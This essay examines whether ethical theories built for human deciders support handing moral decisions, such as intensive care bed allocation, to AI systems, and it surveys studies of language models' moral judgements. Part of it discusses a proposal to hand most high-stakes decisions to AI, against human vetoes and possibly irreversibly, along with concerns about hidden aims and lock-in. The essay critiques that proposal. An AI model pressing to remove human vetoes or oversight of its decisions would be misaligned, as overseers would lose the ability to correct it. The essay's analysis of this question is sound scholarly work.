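# Whether human-centred ethical frameworks support delegating moral decisions to AI systems

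## Moral decisions, delegation and what ethical theories assume about the decider

Delegating a moral decision to an AI system means letting the system make a choice whose quality depends on weighing people's claims, rights or welfare, as well as on getting facts right. Philosophers study this practice under the headings of machine ethics and robot ethics, mostly using theories that earlier philosophers developed for human beings. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, a survey of the field, Misselhorn (2022) lists two open questions that are easy to confuse: whether there are moral decisions that people should not hand to machines, and whether moral theories designed for human social life can guide machines at all.

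*Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit* (Scully, Goldberg and Sade, 2025) offers a good test case, set on an invented but typical hospital morning. Dr Valerie Goodwill runs the operating schedule and directs the surgical intensive care unit. She had two free beds until 4:30 am, when a trauma patient arrived who will need one of them. That leaves one bed for two cancer patients who are waiting for operations and will each need intensive care afterwards.

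Lucille Webster is 70 and frail, and smoked heavily for many years. Her son, a chest surgeon, has cleared a week of patients to be with her. Luis Suarez is 55 and speaks limited English. He had no insurance or paid sick leave, and the first doctor he saw examined him hastily and prescribed ulcer medication for what turned out to be oesophageal cancer. The two are about equal medically. Scully argues for Webster and Goldberg for Suarez, and Sade ends by remarking that Goodwill might flip a coin.

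More test results would not help her much. Her decision is a moral one because she has to work out whether a son's presence counts, whether past mistreatment gives a patient a stronger claim, and how to compare one person's lost week with another's. Other decisions risk more than a postponement. *Admission to intensive care*, an article on very old patients, points out that when beds run short, some people who could benefit must go without, and will probably suffer more illness and death as a result.

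### Four arrangements

Suppose the hospital buys software to help. The software might only inform Goodwill, by estimating each patient's risk of complications or the hours until another bed comes free. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which ranks every patient on the unit by the risk of getting worse over the next six hours. The ranking shows staff whom to see first but doesn't recommend any treatment.

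The software might instead recommend that Goodwill operate on Webster first, perhaps with reasons. She remains free to overrule it, so she is taking advice and making the decision herself rather than delegating it.

In a third arrangement, the software applies a rule that humans set. The hospital's ethics committee might decide that, between clinically equal patients, whoever finished preparatory treatment longer ago goes first. Suarez finished six weeks ago and Webster five, so Suarez gets the bed. The committee made the moral judgement when it wrote the rule, and nobody weighs Suarez against Webster when the bed is assigned. A lottery is also such a rule. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, includes random choice among the ways to design a machine's decisions, because when deliberately choosing between two wrongs is itself a problem, the choice can be left to chance.

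Finally, the software might read both files, decide how much the son's visit and the missed diagnosis matter, and assign the bed itself. Only then would the hospital have fully delegated a moral decision, because no human would have compared the claims, either for these patients or in advance.

These distinctions are not sharp. If Goodwill has a full list at 6 am and accepts every recommendation, the software is making the decisions, whatever role the manual gives it. Rules can also leave room for judgement. Scully and Goldberg each argue that their own patient would suffer more from a delay, so a machine told to "favour the patient whom delay would harm more" would have to do most of the weighing of harms itself.

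### Where systems already settle such decisions

Intensive care has not gone far in delegating decisions to AI, and Goodwill still appears to be the one who decides. When Freyer and colleagues searched for devices on the market, they found that most supported diagnosis, for instance by reading X-rays or heart traces, and a few helped with administrative tasks such as discharge. As of May 2025, regulators had approved only two medical devices built on large language models, one in the EU and one in the UK.

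AI use is further along in American health insurance. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* cites a 2024–25 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in which 84 percent of health insurers used AI for sensitive processes, including prior authorisation. Since January 2026 the federal government has also piloted AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states for traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

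Insurers and their critics dispute how much these AI systems decide. UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna all say that AI does not deny care. Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, calls that technically true in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* (August 2026). She says the software approves simple requests on its own and sends the rest to a human reviewer, so it determines which patients risk a refusal. Both sides have money at stake, but they can agree that software settles some approvals, and much of their argument is over whether routing a case counts as deciding it. Most of what the software does seems to be applying rules, but this is hard for outsiders to confirm because, as Sutter complains, insurers often treat their criteria as proprietary.

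Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, found doctors and patients describing the Medicare pilot as "horrendous", while federal officials defended prior authorisation as a way to cut fraud and contain costs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the pilot's records and obtained about 1,000 pages. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says they show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. However, the delays alone do not show that AI is the cause, and traditional Medicare patients had seen fewer denials before the pilot began. Some of the problems may come from the new approval step, whether a person or an AI carries it out.

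The evidence on machines that weigh the claims themselves comes from experiments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested language models on allocating scarce medical resources. The models identified who bore moral responsibility about as accurately as people do, but systematically allocated the resources without regard to that judgment. A model like that would presumably ignore Webster's smoking. Whether it should is the kind of question Goodwill has to decide.

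### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The four arrangements concern who makes the decision. Machines can also be classified by what kind of agent they are, and most writers start with the philosopher James Moor's classification. The least demanding category in his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) is the ethical-impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.

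Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

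Moor had to take his example of explicit agents from fiction, citing Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. His 2009 description of a sophisticated real one as futuristic is now dated. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that frontier language models can already pick out the morally relevant features of unfamiliar cases and reason from them to a judgment, more consistently across framings than typical human subjects do. It concedes that this may still fall short of the capacity for justice that John Rawls attributed to persons.

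Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, contends that the weaker "agents" in Moor's scheme are not agents at all. Semler, in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, accepts that moral agency is demanding but drops consciousness from Moor's list. In her view an entity needs the capacity to act, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and it could have all of these without being conscious. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, says that lower in the scheme, implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The line between applying a loose rule and weighing claims is blurred in the same way.

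The disagreement also explains why the phrase "artificial moral agent" causes confusion. Engineers often use it to mean a machine built to take moral considerations into account. In the stronger philosophical sense, it means a machine that can itself act rightly or wrongly and is bound by duties. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that questions about a machine's own rights and responsibilities do not arise in the engineers' sense. A system that weighs Webster against Suarez could be an artificial moral agent in that sense without owing either of them anything.

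### What the theories evaluate

Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative would have better consequences. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure consequences by everyone's welfare, counted equally. Scully reasons this way when she mentions that the son's own patients might lose their operations if he has to rearrange his schedule again.

Duty-based (deontological) theories evaluate acts and the reasons behind them. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is a duty. W. D. Ross was less strict and listed several duties that an agent must balance case by case. Postponing Suarez as a courtesy to a fellow surgeon would bother a Kantian even if everything turned out well.

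Contractualists judge a decision by whether it can be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Here the decision has to be justifiable to whoever loses the bed. Suarez could surely reject a principle that favoured patients with doctors in the family, but he would find it harder to reject a fair lottery.

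Virtue ethicists hold that the right act is the one a virtuous person would do in the circumstances. When virtues such as kindness and fairness conflict, that person must use practical wisdom to decide what to do. Dignum mentions that, on this view, regret is an appropriate response to a moral dilemma. Goodwill ought to feel regret about the patient she sends home, even if she chose well, and software has no obvious counterpart to this response.

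Care ethics, which grew out of work by Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s, focuses on relationships. Its defenders think good decisions come from attending to the needs of particular people who depend on one another, and they distrust attempts to settle everything by impartial principle. They see a son at the bedside, or an interpreter whom Suarez trusts, as very important to a good decision.

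### What the theories assume about the decider

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by philosophers and engineers, observe that all moral theories so far presuppose a human reasoner. They add that these theories also make two subtler assumptions, that the agent can understand right and wrong and that it shares "considered judgments", the common-sense agreements on which ethical argument relies. They illustrate the lack of these judgments with a puzzle called Cake or Death, in which a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake, a question humans can answer without a theory. Given what language models can do, the lack of such judgments looks like a smaller problem now than in 2017.

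Not every ethical theory assumes a human decider. Kant addressed the moral law to rational beings in general, and the consequentialist standard doesn't mention a decider. But when philosophers work out what a theory requires in practice, they nearly always imagine a person carrying it out, and a person combines several features that a machine might have separately or lack. Four of these features matter for delegation.

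A human decider acts for reasons. Goodwill could give Suarez the bed because he has waited longer or because she dislikes Webster's surgeon. A Kantian or a virtue ethicist would consider these very different decisions, even though Suarez gets the bed either way. Misselhorn explains that, on the standard account, a reason for action combines a belief with a desire or some similar attitude. Philosophers disagree about whether machines have either. Some follow Daniel Dennett in holding that it is enough if treating a system as though it had beliefs and desires is the best way to predict its behaviour, while others hold that the system must actually have them.

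A human decider can also answer for the decision. Brey (2014) describes a standard conception of moral agency on which only rational adults count as moral agents, because only they can reason morally, and we expect only them to behave morally and hold only them to account when they don't. Moor suggests that we could treat a faulty robot as the cause of the harm and repair it. Doing so is not the same as blaming the robot, and it leaves room for a responsibility gap, a harm for which some agent seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. *Autonomised harming*, by Eggert, raises a related, more fundamental difficulty, which is that our moral framework relies on rights and duties to determine when harming someone is permissible, and artificial agents have neither.

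Many theories take account of the decider's own life by granting agent-relative permissions, which let people give their own projects and relationships more weight than an impartial view would. Such a permission means Goodwill need not sell her house to pay for another bed. A machine without interests has no use for this permission, and a contractualist who weighs everyone's burdens will find that the machine bears none. Virtue ethics may face a bigger problem, since on the traditional view the virtues enable a person to live well, and it's unclear what they would be for in something that has no life to live.

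Lastly, the imagined decider faces single cases with limited knowledge. Goodwill knows the patients' names but not who will arrive tomorrow. A software company decides once, in advance, for every hospital that installs its program, and knows none of the patients. In a talk for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the philosopher Todd Karhu considered three such differences between programming a machine and acting in its place. The programmer doesn't know whom the act will affect, the program may repeat the act many times, and other people can see the program beforehand and adjust to it.

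This last assumption is the weakest of the four, because many humans don't fit it either. Scully cites a review of 21 sets of guidelines for allocating critical care during COVID-19, and the committees that wrote such guidelines were also deciding in advance for strangers. Ethical theories already offer a fair amount of guidance on policy. It is harder to find humans who don't fit the other three assumptions, at least among competent adults.

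### Two questions that come apart

Assuming a human decider does not prevent ethical theories from justifying delegation to an AI system, even without revision, because humans make the choice to delegate. The members of a hospital board considering whether to buy the software act for reasons, answer for what they do and have lives of their own, so every theory applies to their choice. Karhu similarly argues that although a present-day autonomous system has no obligations or permissions, the act of programming it is plainly open to moral evaluation.

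Human-centred ethical theories could support or oppose delegating a moral decision to a machine without being revised. Moor thought that a machine might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and more fairly than the human relief effort did. If that is correct, an ordinary consequentialist can approve of using one. Moor also grants that a robot might be competent to choose someone's next meal, but says that she would probably still be justified in wanting to choose for herself, which fits the familiar idea of respect for autonomy.

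Arguments for revising our ethical framework can support either delegating more to machines or holding back. Karhu and Francis argue in *Getting Machines to Do Your Dirty Work* that we may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do. They therefore reject the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that we may program a machine to do something if and only if a human may do it. If they are right, we must give up a principle that many people would find natural, and we may leave more to machines. But someone persuaded by Eggert that agents without duties don't fit our framework might keep life-and-death decisions in human hands until there is a framework that such agents do fit.

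## The case from better outcomes

The simplest reason for a hospital board to let software assign its intensive care beds is that patients might do better. For a consequentialist, that would settle the matter. The argument runs:

1. The right choice of decider is the one with the best expected results, meaning the average of everything that might happen, weighted by how likely each outcome is.
2. For some moral decisions, some machine will have better expected results than the available humans.
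3. So people should delegate those decisions to that machine.

The argument is valid, and it doesn't require the machine to understand right and wrong or be accountable for its decisions. Many non-consequentialists will reject the first premise as it stands. Eggert, for instance, points to a conflict between reducing harm and rectifying it. But almost everyone thinks results matter to some degree, so the second premise is important even to people who reject the first.

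### Why a machine might do better

In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, the computer scientist Conitzer gives seven reasons for doing so, some of which involve a shortage of humans to make the decisions. A self-driving car that comes upon a crash must either brake hard, at some risk to its passengers, or swerve and perhaps hit the car alongside, and a passenger who hasn't been watching the road cannot usefully take over. An advertising platform decides millions of times whether to show somebody a potentially sensitive advert. A government health line might use AI to save money and spend the savings on preventive care, even if every caller would be better off with a well-trained person.

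Another reason to delegate some decisions is that they are difficult. Kidney exchanges match patients who have a willing but incompatible donor with one another's donors. Even finding the match that allows the most transplants is computationally hard, and someone also has to decide whether a patient's age or dependants should count. A committee could choose from a shortlist, but the software would need to make moral judgements to draw up a good shortlist. Software may also predict the effects of a new drug better than any chemist can, without being able to explain its predictions.

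Conitzer's remaining reasons are that people decide badly when drunk, exhausted or personally involved, and that they sometimes take bribes. Nobody can bribe a program, and auditors can test it on as many made-up cases as they like, though it may still have learned unfair biases from its training data.

Conitzer doesn't claim that these benefits outweigh the risks. Several of his reasons also compare the machine with weak alternatives, either a panicked swerve or no individual decision at all. The second premise is easiest to defend in such cases, and harder to defend in the case of Dr Goodwill, who has two files in front of her and some time to think.

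*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further, arguing that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including how to use the resources of distant space. Its author, a utilitarian blogger who writes under that name, published it in June as a guest of the research group Forethought. The essay argues that machines could become much more virtuous than people because developers can build them with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. Machines could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up if technology starts changing too quickly for humans to follow.

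Much of the essay's case rests on the claim that societies make serious moral errors. Past societies routinely practised oppression and torture, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to avoid going badly wrong. The essay's main candidate for a present-day error is our indifference to wild animal suffering. A future error might be neglecting digital minds (conscious software), which could vastly outnumber humans. Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to ignore an AI system that merely advised them to take either problem seriously, and so concludes that advice won't be enough.

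The essay does not propose handing this much over to current systems. Before a full handoff, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, and are willing to change their values rather than make them permanent. They should also have stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions, and a record of success in lower-stakes work such as running a company.

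The second premise would be very hard to deny for a machine that met all these conditions, but it is difficult to find out whether a machine meets them. One sign of progress, according to Bentham's Bulldog, is that current models give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people do. However, good answers are weak evidence of good decisions, as *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* showed with models that had to allocate resources.

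### Should the machine calculate consequences?

Choosing a machine for its results doesn't commit a board to having the machine work out the results of each option and pick the best. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) replied to critics who rejected the theory because it is so hard to apply to concrete situations. He argued that they had failed to separate an account of what makes acts right, which philosophers now call a criterion of rightness, from a procedure for making decisions.

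Railton (1984) developed the distinction between objective and subjective consequentialism. An objective consequentialist holds that the right act is whichever available act would in fact do the most good. A subjective consequentialist holds that we should always deliberate by trying to identify that act. Someone can accept the first view and reject the second. A person who trains herself to help at once in emergencies will occasionally make a mistake she would have caught by stopping to think, but she will do more good overall than if she always stopped. In an extreme case, if a demon would punish humanity unless people reasoned like Kantians, consequentialists would have good reason to become Kantians, but their criterion of rightness would stay the same.

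Eggleston (2014) calls this sort of view indirect utilitarianism in *Act utilitarianism*. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. Railton holds that how best to decide is an empirical question, and that the answer can vary with the situation.

When a board chooses a machine, it chooses a decision procedure. A consequentialist board could therefore buy a machine that runs a lottery, applies the ethics committee's rule or follows Kantian principles, provided that patients do best under it. The board could be right to keep using the machine even if it thought the machine had made the wrong choice between Webster and Suarez.

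Consequentialists usually recommend rules to humans because we are biased, slow and easily distracted. Railton mentions a timid employee who knows that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A machine does not get nervous and has no relatives to favour. Della Foresta (2020) argues in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* that machines would calculate welfare more reliably and impartially than people could. If so, some of the advice to follow rules does not apply to machines.

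Even a fast machine may not have time to calculate which action leads to the best outcome. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar as an example. Some ingredients taste good alone and terrible together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to judge every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to judge at one per second. Each new ingredient doubles the work, so faster hardware soon stops helping. A machine that judged a billion salads per second would need about a second for 30 ingredients, 13 days for 50 and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke mistakenly gives the last figure as 37 billion years.)

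Actions combine into plans in the same way. Suppose an oracle could give the machine the exact value of any plan. With four possible actions, each used at most once, the machine would have to check 15 plans, or 64 if the order matters, as it does when a ward has to discharge one patient before it can admit another. With ten actions, it would have to check 1,023 plans, or nearly ten million if the order matters.

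Real machines have no oracle and must predict the effects of each plan. A standard method is to represent causes and effects as a network and calculate how likely each effect is. In general, both calculating and approximating these probabilities are NP-hard, which means that computer scientists don't expect to find a method that stays fast on every large network. If the machine must also plan for an unlimited future with incomplete information, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best that limited resources allow.

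Rules can greatly reduce the computation a moral decision requires. Stenseke cites a study by Lindner and colleagues in which checking a plan against duties on actions took time proportional to the plan's length, while the utilitarian check was far harder. However, someone must first gather the knowledge that makes a rule reliable, and the machine must recognise when the rule applies. "Do not harm others" is fairly clear for a self-driving car, which mostly has to avoid collisions, but less clear for a classroom robot, which could cause harm in many more ways.

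None of this shows that humans would do better, since they face the same complexity with less computing power. These are also mostly worst-case results, and many real problems are small or have a structure that makes them easier. Goodwill has one bed and two patients, so the number of combinations isn't what makes her decision hard. Della Foresta aims for a machine at least as ethical as a human, and expects machines to use rules of thumb as we do.

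So a consequentialist should still want machines to rely on rules and shortcuts, but not necessarily the ones that suit people. A program can apply a rule with 400 exceptions, more than any doctor would remember. Choosing the shortcut is itself a moral decision. Stenseke compares two machines, one that picks the option with the best expected result and one that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They need about the same amount of computing but can choose very different acts.

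### An invented example: one flaw, 10,000 cases

Whoever buys the machine faces the same choice. A health system, for example, might have to settle 10,000 disputes over intensive care beds. If its human decision-makers err in 6 percent of cases, independently of one another, the expected number of errors is 600, with a standard deviation of about 24, so the total will almost certainly fall between 500 and 700.

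The alternative is a single machine, installed in every hospital. There is a 95 percent chance that it works as intended and errs in 2 percent of cases, which makes about 200 errors. There is a 5 percent chance that it has a flaw nobody has noticed, perhaps a field in the patient record that it reads backwards, and then it errs in half of all cases. Every hospital has the same flaw, so the errors don't cancel out, and the total comes to about 5,000. The expected number of errors is:

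0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 5,000 = 190 + 250 = 440

Anyone who wants to minimise expected errors should choose the machine, which would make 160 fewer on average. But if the chance of a flaw is more than one in 12, the humans would make fewer. It would be difficult to tell a 5 percent chance of an unknown flaw from a 9 percent chance before using the machine. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Railton warns that the balance of gains and losses matters, not just how often people act rightly. If the machine's errors were 40 percent worse on average, its advantage would disappear.

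A board that wants to make the worst case as mild as possible would keep the humans, but it isn't obvious that a consequentialist can defend that choice. If each error harms one patient and the harms simply add up, keeping the humans makes the total predictable but harms 160 more patients on average. Keeping them makes more sense if harm grows faster than the number of errors, for instance because 5,000 failures at once would overwhelm the hospitals or destroy public trust. If harm grew with the square of the number of errors, the machine's expected harm would be more than three times that of the humans. The board could then reject the machine on ordinary expected-value grounds, even though it would make fewer errors on average.

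The ability to correct errors makes a bigger difference. Suppose the health system stops after 500 cases and reviews 50 of them. A sound machine will have made about one error in those 50 and a flawed one about 25, so the reviewers will almost certainly notice the problem. If they do, humans take over the other 9,500 cases. The flawed machine will have made 250 errors and the humans will make 570, for a total of 820.

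| Decider | Errors if the machine is sound | Errors if it is flawed | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Machine, no review | 200 | 5,000 | 440 |
| Machine, review after 500 cases | 200 | 820 | 231 |

If there is a review, the machine is worth trying unless the chance of a flaw exceeds about 64 percent. It is also the better choice if harm grows with the square of the number of errors. A cautious board should therefore care less about the exact risk than about whether it would notice a flaw and could switch back.

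Whether an institution can effectively review a machine's moral decisions depends partly on why it delegated them. If the reason is scale or cost, Conitzer suggests reviewing a sample of decisions, and reviewing more often when each decision matters more. If the reason is speed, no human can check a decision before it takes effect, and he sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could be. Review is also weak when the machine is used for insights that humans lack. If the machine was adopted to prevent favouritism, letting officials overrule it brings the favouritism back. As a compromise, Conitzer suggests letting only a supermajority of human judges overrule it.

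The example favours the humans by assuming that they err independently. Real doctors share training, guidelines and prejudices, so their errors are correlated. Bentham's Bulldog's argument from history is about this kind of error. When a whole society believes that some people don't matter morally, adding more deciders from that society won't help.

The essay also suggests handing over decisions only when leading models from several companies agree. This is meant to protect against any one company's narrow interests, but it might also catch hidden flaws. It would be less likely to catch them if the companies trained their models on similar data, since the models could then share the same flaw.

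### Errors by whose standard, and compared with whom?

The figures of 6 and 2 percent depend on someone being able to tell a wrong decision from a right one. Sometimes this is easy. If Webster got the bed because a clerk had swapped the files, nobody would defend the decision. But Scully and Goldberg disagreed about the same two patients, so Goldberg would consider a machine that always favoured patients like Suarez excellent, while Scully would consider it unreliable.

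Conitzer points out that moral reasoning, unlike logic and probability, has no widely accepted mathematical framework. He thinks the most promising approach for now is for machines to learn from human judgements, although these are imperfect. This makes improvement hard to measure, because a machine scored on its agreement with human judgements would score worse if it corrected a common human prejudice. Stenseke similarly objects that moral machine learning requires developers to have a measure of moral success before training starts, so they have to assume answers to the questions they hoped the machine would help with.

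People who disagree about the standard can differ enormously in how they rate the same world. Bentham's Bulldog compares totalists, who want the greatest total welfare, with critical-level theorists, who think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the way to maximise total welfare is to create huge numbers of barely good lives, a totalist might find the critical-level theorist's ideal world only about 1 percent as good as it could have been, and the critical-level theorist might regard the totalist's ideal world as worse than nothing.

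Bentham's Bulldog proposes letting the systems work out which moral theory is true. If there are no moral truths, they should follow a compromise that weights each theory by the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. To check that the systems are good enough at philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers and designing benchmarks, but also says that philosophers haven't agreed on these questions. Philosophers could probably tell whether a system argues well, but it is less clear how they would know it had reached the right conclusion.

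The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. The machine might do better than Goodwill at the end of a night shift but worse than a rested Goodwill or a committee with a week to decide. Stenseke observes that making moral decisions well in a classroom requires something quite different from making them well in fast traffic. In his later doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), he argues that developers should start from the particular human practice in which a machine will work. A board can therefore infer little about one kind of decision from a machine's good record in another, and the second premise needs separate evidence for each kind.

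To justify delegation, the machine has to make better decisions than a human who takes a machine's advice, such as Goodwill with the software's recommendation in front of her. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that such partnerships will be best for a while, as human-engine teams once were in chess, but argues that a human veto would eventually only make things worse, like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's moves.

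The analogy is limited because chess players agree on what counts as winning. We know the beginner's vetoes are bad because they would make Carlsen lose more games. When a person and a machine disagree about a moral question, there may be no agreed result that would show who was right. A weaker judge's veto can also be useful if she saves it for blatant errors. A doctor who overruled the machine only when it ranked the most urgent patient last might prevent many of the 5,000 errors, and would do little harm if the machine was sound.

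### Can people take the decision back?

A review after 500 cases helps only if the hospitals can return to human deciders. That might be impossible after a handoff on the scale that Bentham's Bulldog has in mind, which could lock in whatever values the systems had at the time. Bentham's Bulldog responds that we should choose reflective systems, which would keep revising their values, and train them to be wary of lock-in. Bentham's Bulldog also recommends a legal process for humans to take back control, and adds that leaving humans in charge carries a similar risk, since they have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods.

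The point about humans is fair. The appeal to reflection is less convincing, because a system revises its values by its own standards. If it reflects in a flawed way, more reflection may take it further from the truth, and someone outside the system would have to notice the error, which makes the legal process essential.

But a legal way to reverse the handoff is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Bentham's Bulldog opposes a human veto partly because people would reject the recommendations that matter most, such as drastic action on behalf of wild animals. Those same people could end the handoff, and would presumably do so for the same reason. A reversible handoff therefore leaves humans with a slower veto, while an irreversible one depends entirely on how good the evidence of alignment was beforehand.

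The essay's estimates could make a handoff look attractive even if it would probably fail. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future optimised for a compromise between moral theories would have less than 10 percent of the value of the best possible future, and that the default future, without a handoff, would have less than 10 percent of the value of the compromise future. The default would then have less than 1 percent of the value of the best future, so a 2 percent chance of the best future would be better than the default even if the other 98 percent led to nothing of value.

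Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and the essay is mainly about whether to hand off rather than when. A consequentialist who accepted the numbers would still have a reason to refuse the gamble, because they could wait for more testing as long as a later handoff remained possible. Bentham's Bulldog does worry that steps to prevent a handoff in the short term could make one less likely ever to happen. How much weight this deserves depends on how quickly the opportunity might close, which nobody knows. A hospital board has an easier choice because it can try the machine on 500 cases while its doctors go on deciding the rest, and the doctors will still be there if the trial goes badly.

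## How well current AI systems judge moral questions

Any ethical theory that permits delegation will require a competent delegate. Consequentialists care about competence because poor judgement causes harm. A Kantian would think it disrespectful to leave Suarez's operation to a machine that nobody had reason to trust, and Suarez could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. But competence at moral decisions can mean several things, so a hospital that tries a machine on 500 cases has to decide what would count as passing. Researchers who disagree about how well AI systems do are often measuring different kinds of competence.

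### What would count as competence

An AI system might judge moral questions well in several senses. Its verdicts might match those of most people, or those of experts. It might be consistent, reaching the same verdict in cases that are morally alike. It might be sensitive to the features that matter, so that its verdict can change if a patient gets sicker but not if he gets a different surgeon. Or it might act well, for instance when it controls a hospital's bed-management system instead of answering questions about it.

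A high score on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a high score on another. If most doctors at the hospital took patients with poor English less seriously, a machine that agreed with them would do the same. A machine that always chose the younger patient would be consistent, but many people would think it unfair. Another machine might list all the considerations in Webster's favour and then weigh them absurdly.

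Most research has measured whether language models' moral verdicts agree with a reference standard, such as the answers of online workers or experts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 made this comparison. Twenty-eight checked consistency, only 23 looked at sensitivity to relevant features, and two used interactive scenarios.

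### Agreement with the public and with experts

The best-known favourable result comes from Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters considered the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In a separate experiment, people slightly preferred a GPT model's explanations to those of ordinary participants.

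These ratings show what readers think of the advice, which depends partly on how it is written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by humans and GPT-4 without knowing which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, notes that the human answers came from undergraduates and attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style. Good style has some value when a system gives advice, but it doesn't help patients when the system decides who gets a hospital bed.

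*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) used more specific criteria, drawn from deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The average scores out of 100 were 89 for GPT-5, 84 for Qwen 3.5, 83 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 74 for humans. Practical wisdom was the lowest or second-lowest score for all four. It is also one of the hardest criteria to score objectively, so the differences between the models probably deserve little weight.

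Models look less impressive when researchers compare only their verdicts, not their explanations, with people's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment led by Matthew Grizzard, who had GPT-4o and an older model predict how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the average human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

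Both results can be true because a constant error doesn't affect correlation. If a machine rated every act two points too harshly, its ratings would correlate perfectly with human opinion but be wrong about every act. This might be harmless if the hospital only wanted to rank its patients, but it would matter if patients needed a minimum score to be admitted.

### The same question in different words

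*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a tendency to favour doing nothing. In a hospital, this bias might favour a patient who already has a bed over a newcomer who needs it more. If a model's answers also depend on how a question is worded, two hospitals with slightly different forms could treat identical patients differently.

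A second experiment, with 490 people, replicated the omission bias and found another bias. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model might say no both when asked whether Goodwill should operate on Suarez today and when asked whether she should make him wait. People did not have this bias. 404 Media reports that the bias may come from fine-tuning, the later training in which companies shape a model into a well-behaved chatbot.

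Even small changes in how a question is presented can change a model's moral judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift a model's judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgements from four models. Superficial edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. Different ways of asking for the verdict gave the same result only 67.6 percent of the time. Some of the changes between points of view may be reasonable, because a new narrator can hint at new facts, but that doesn't justify the changes caused by asking for the verdict differently.

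Many of these models are now old. In the largest test of newer ones, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models through 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. A model that answers "yes" might be endorsing the proposal, or it might favour the word "yes" or whichever option comes first. To separate these explanations, Huang asked each question in both directions, swapped the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

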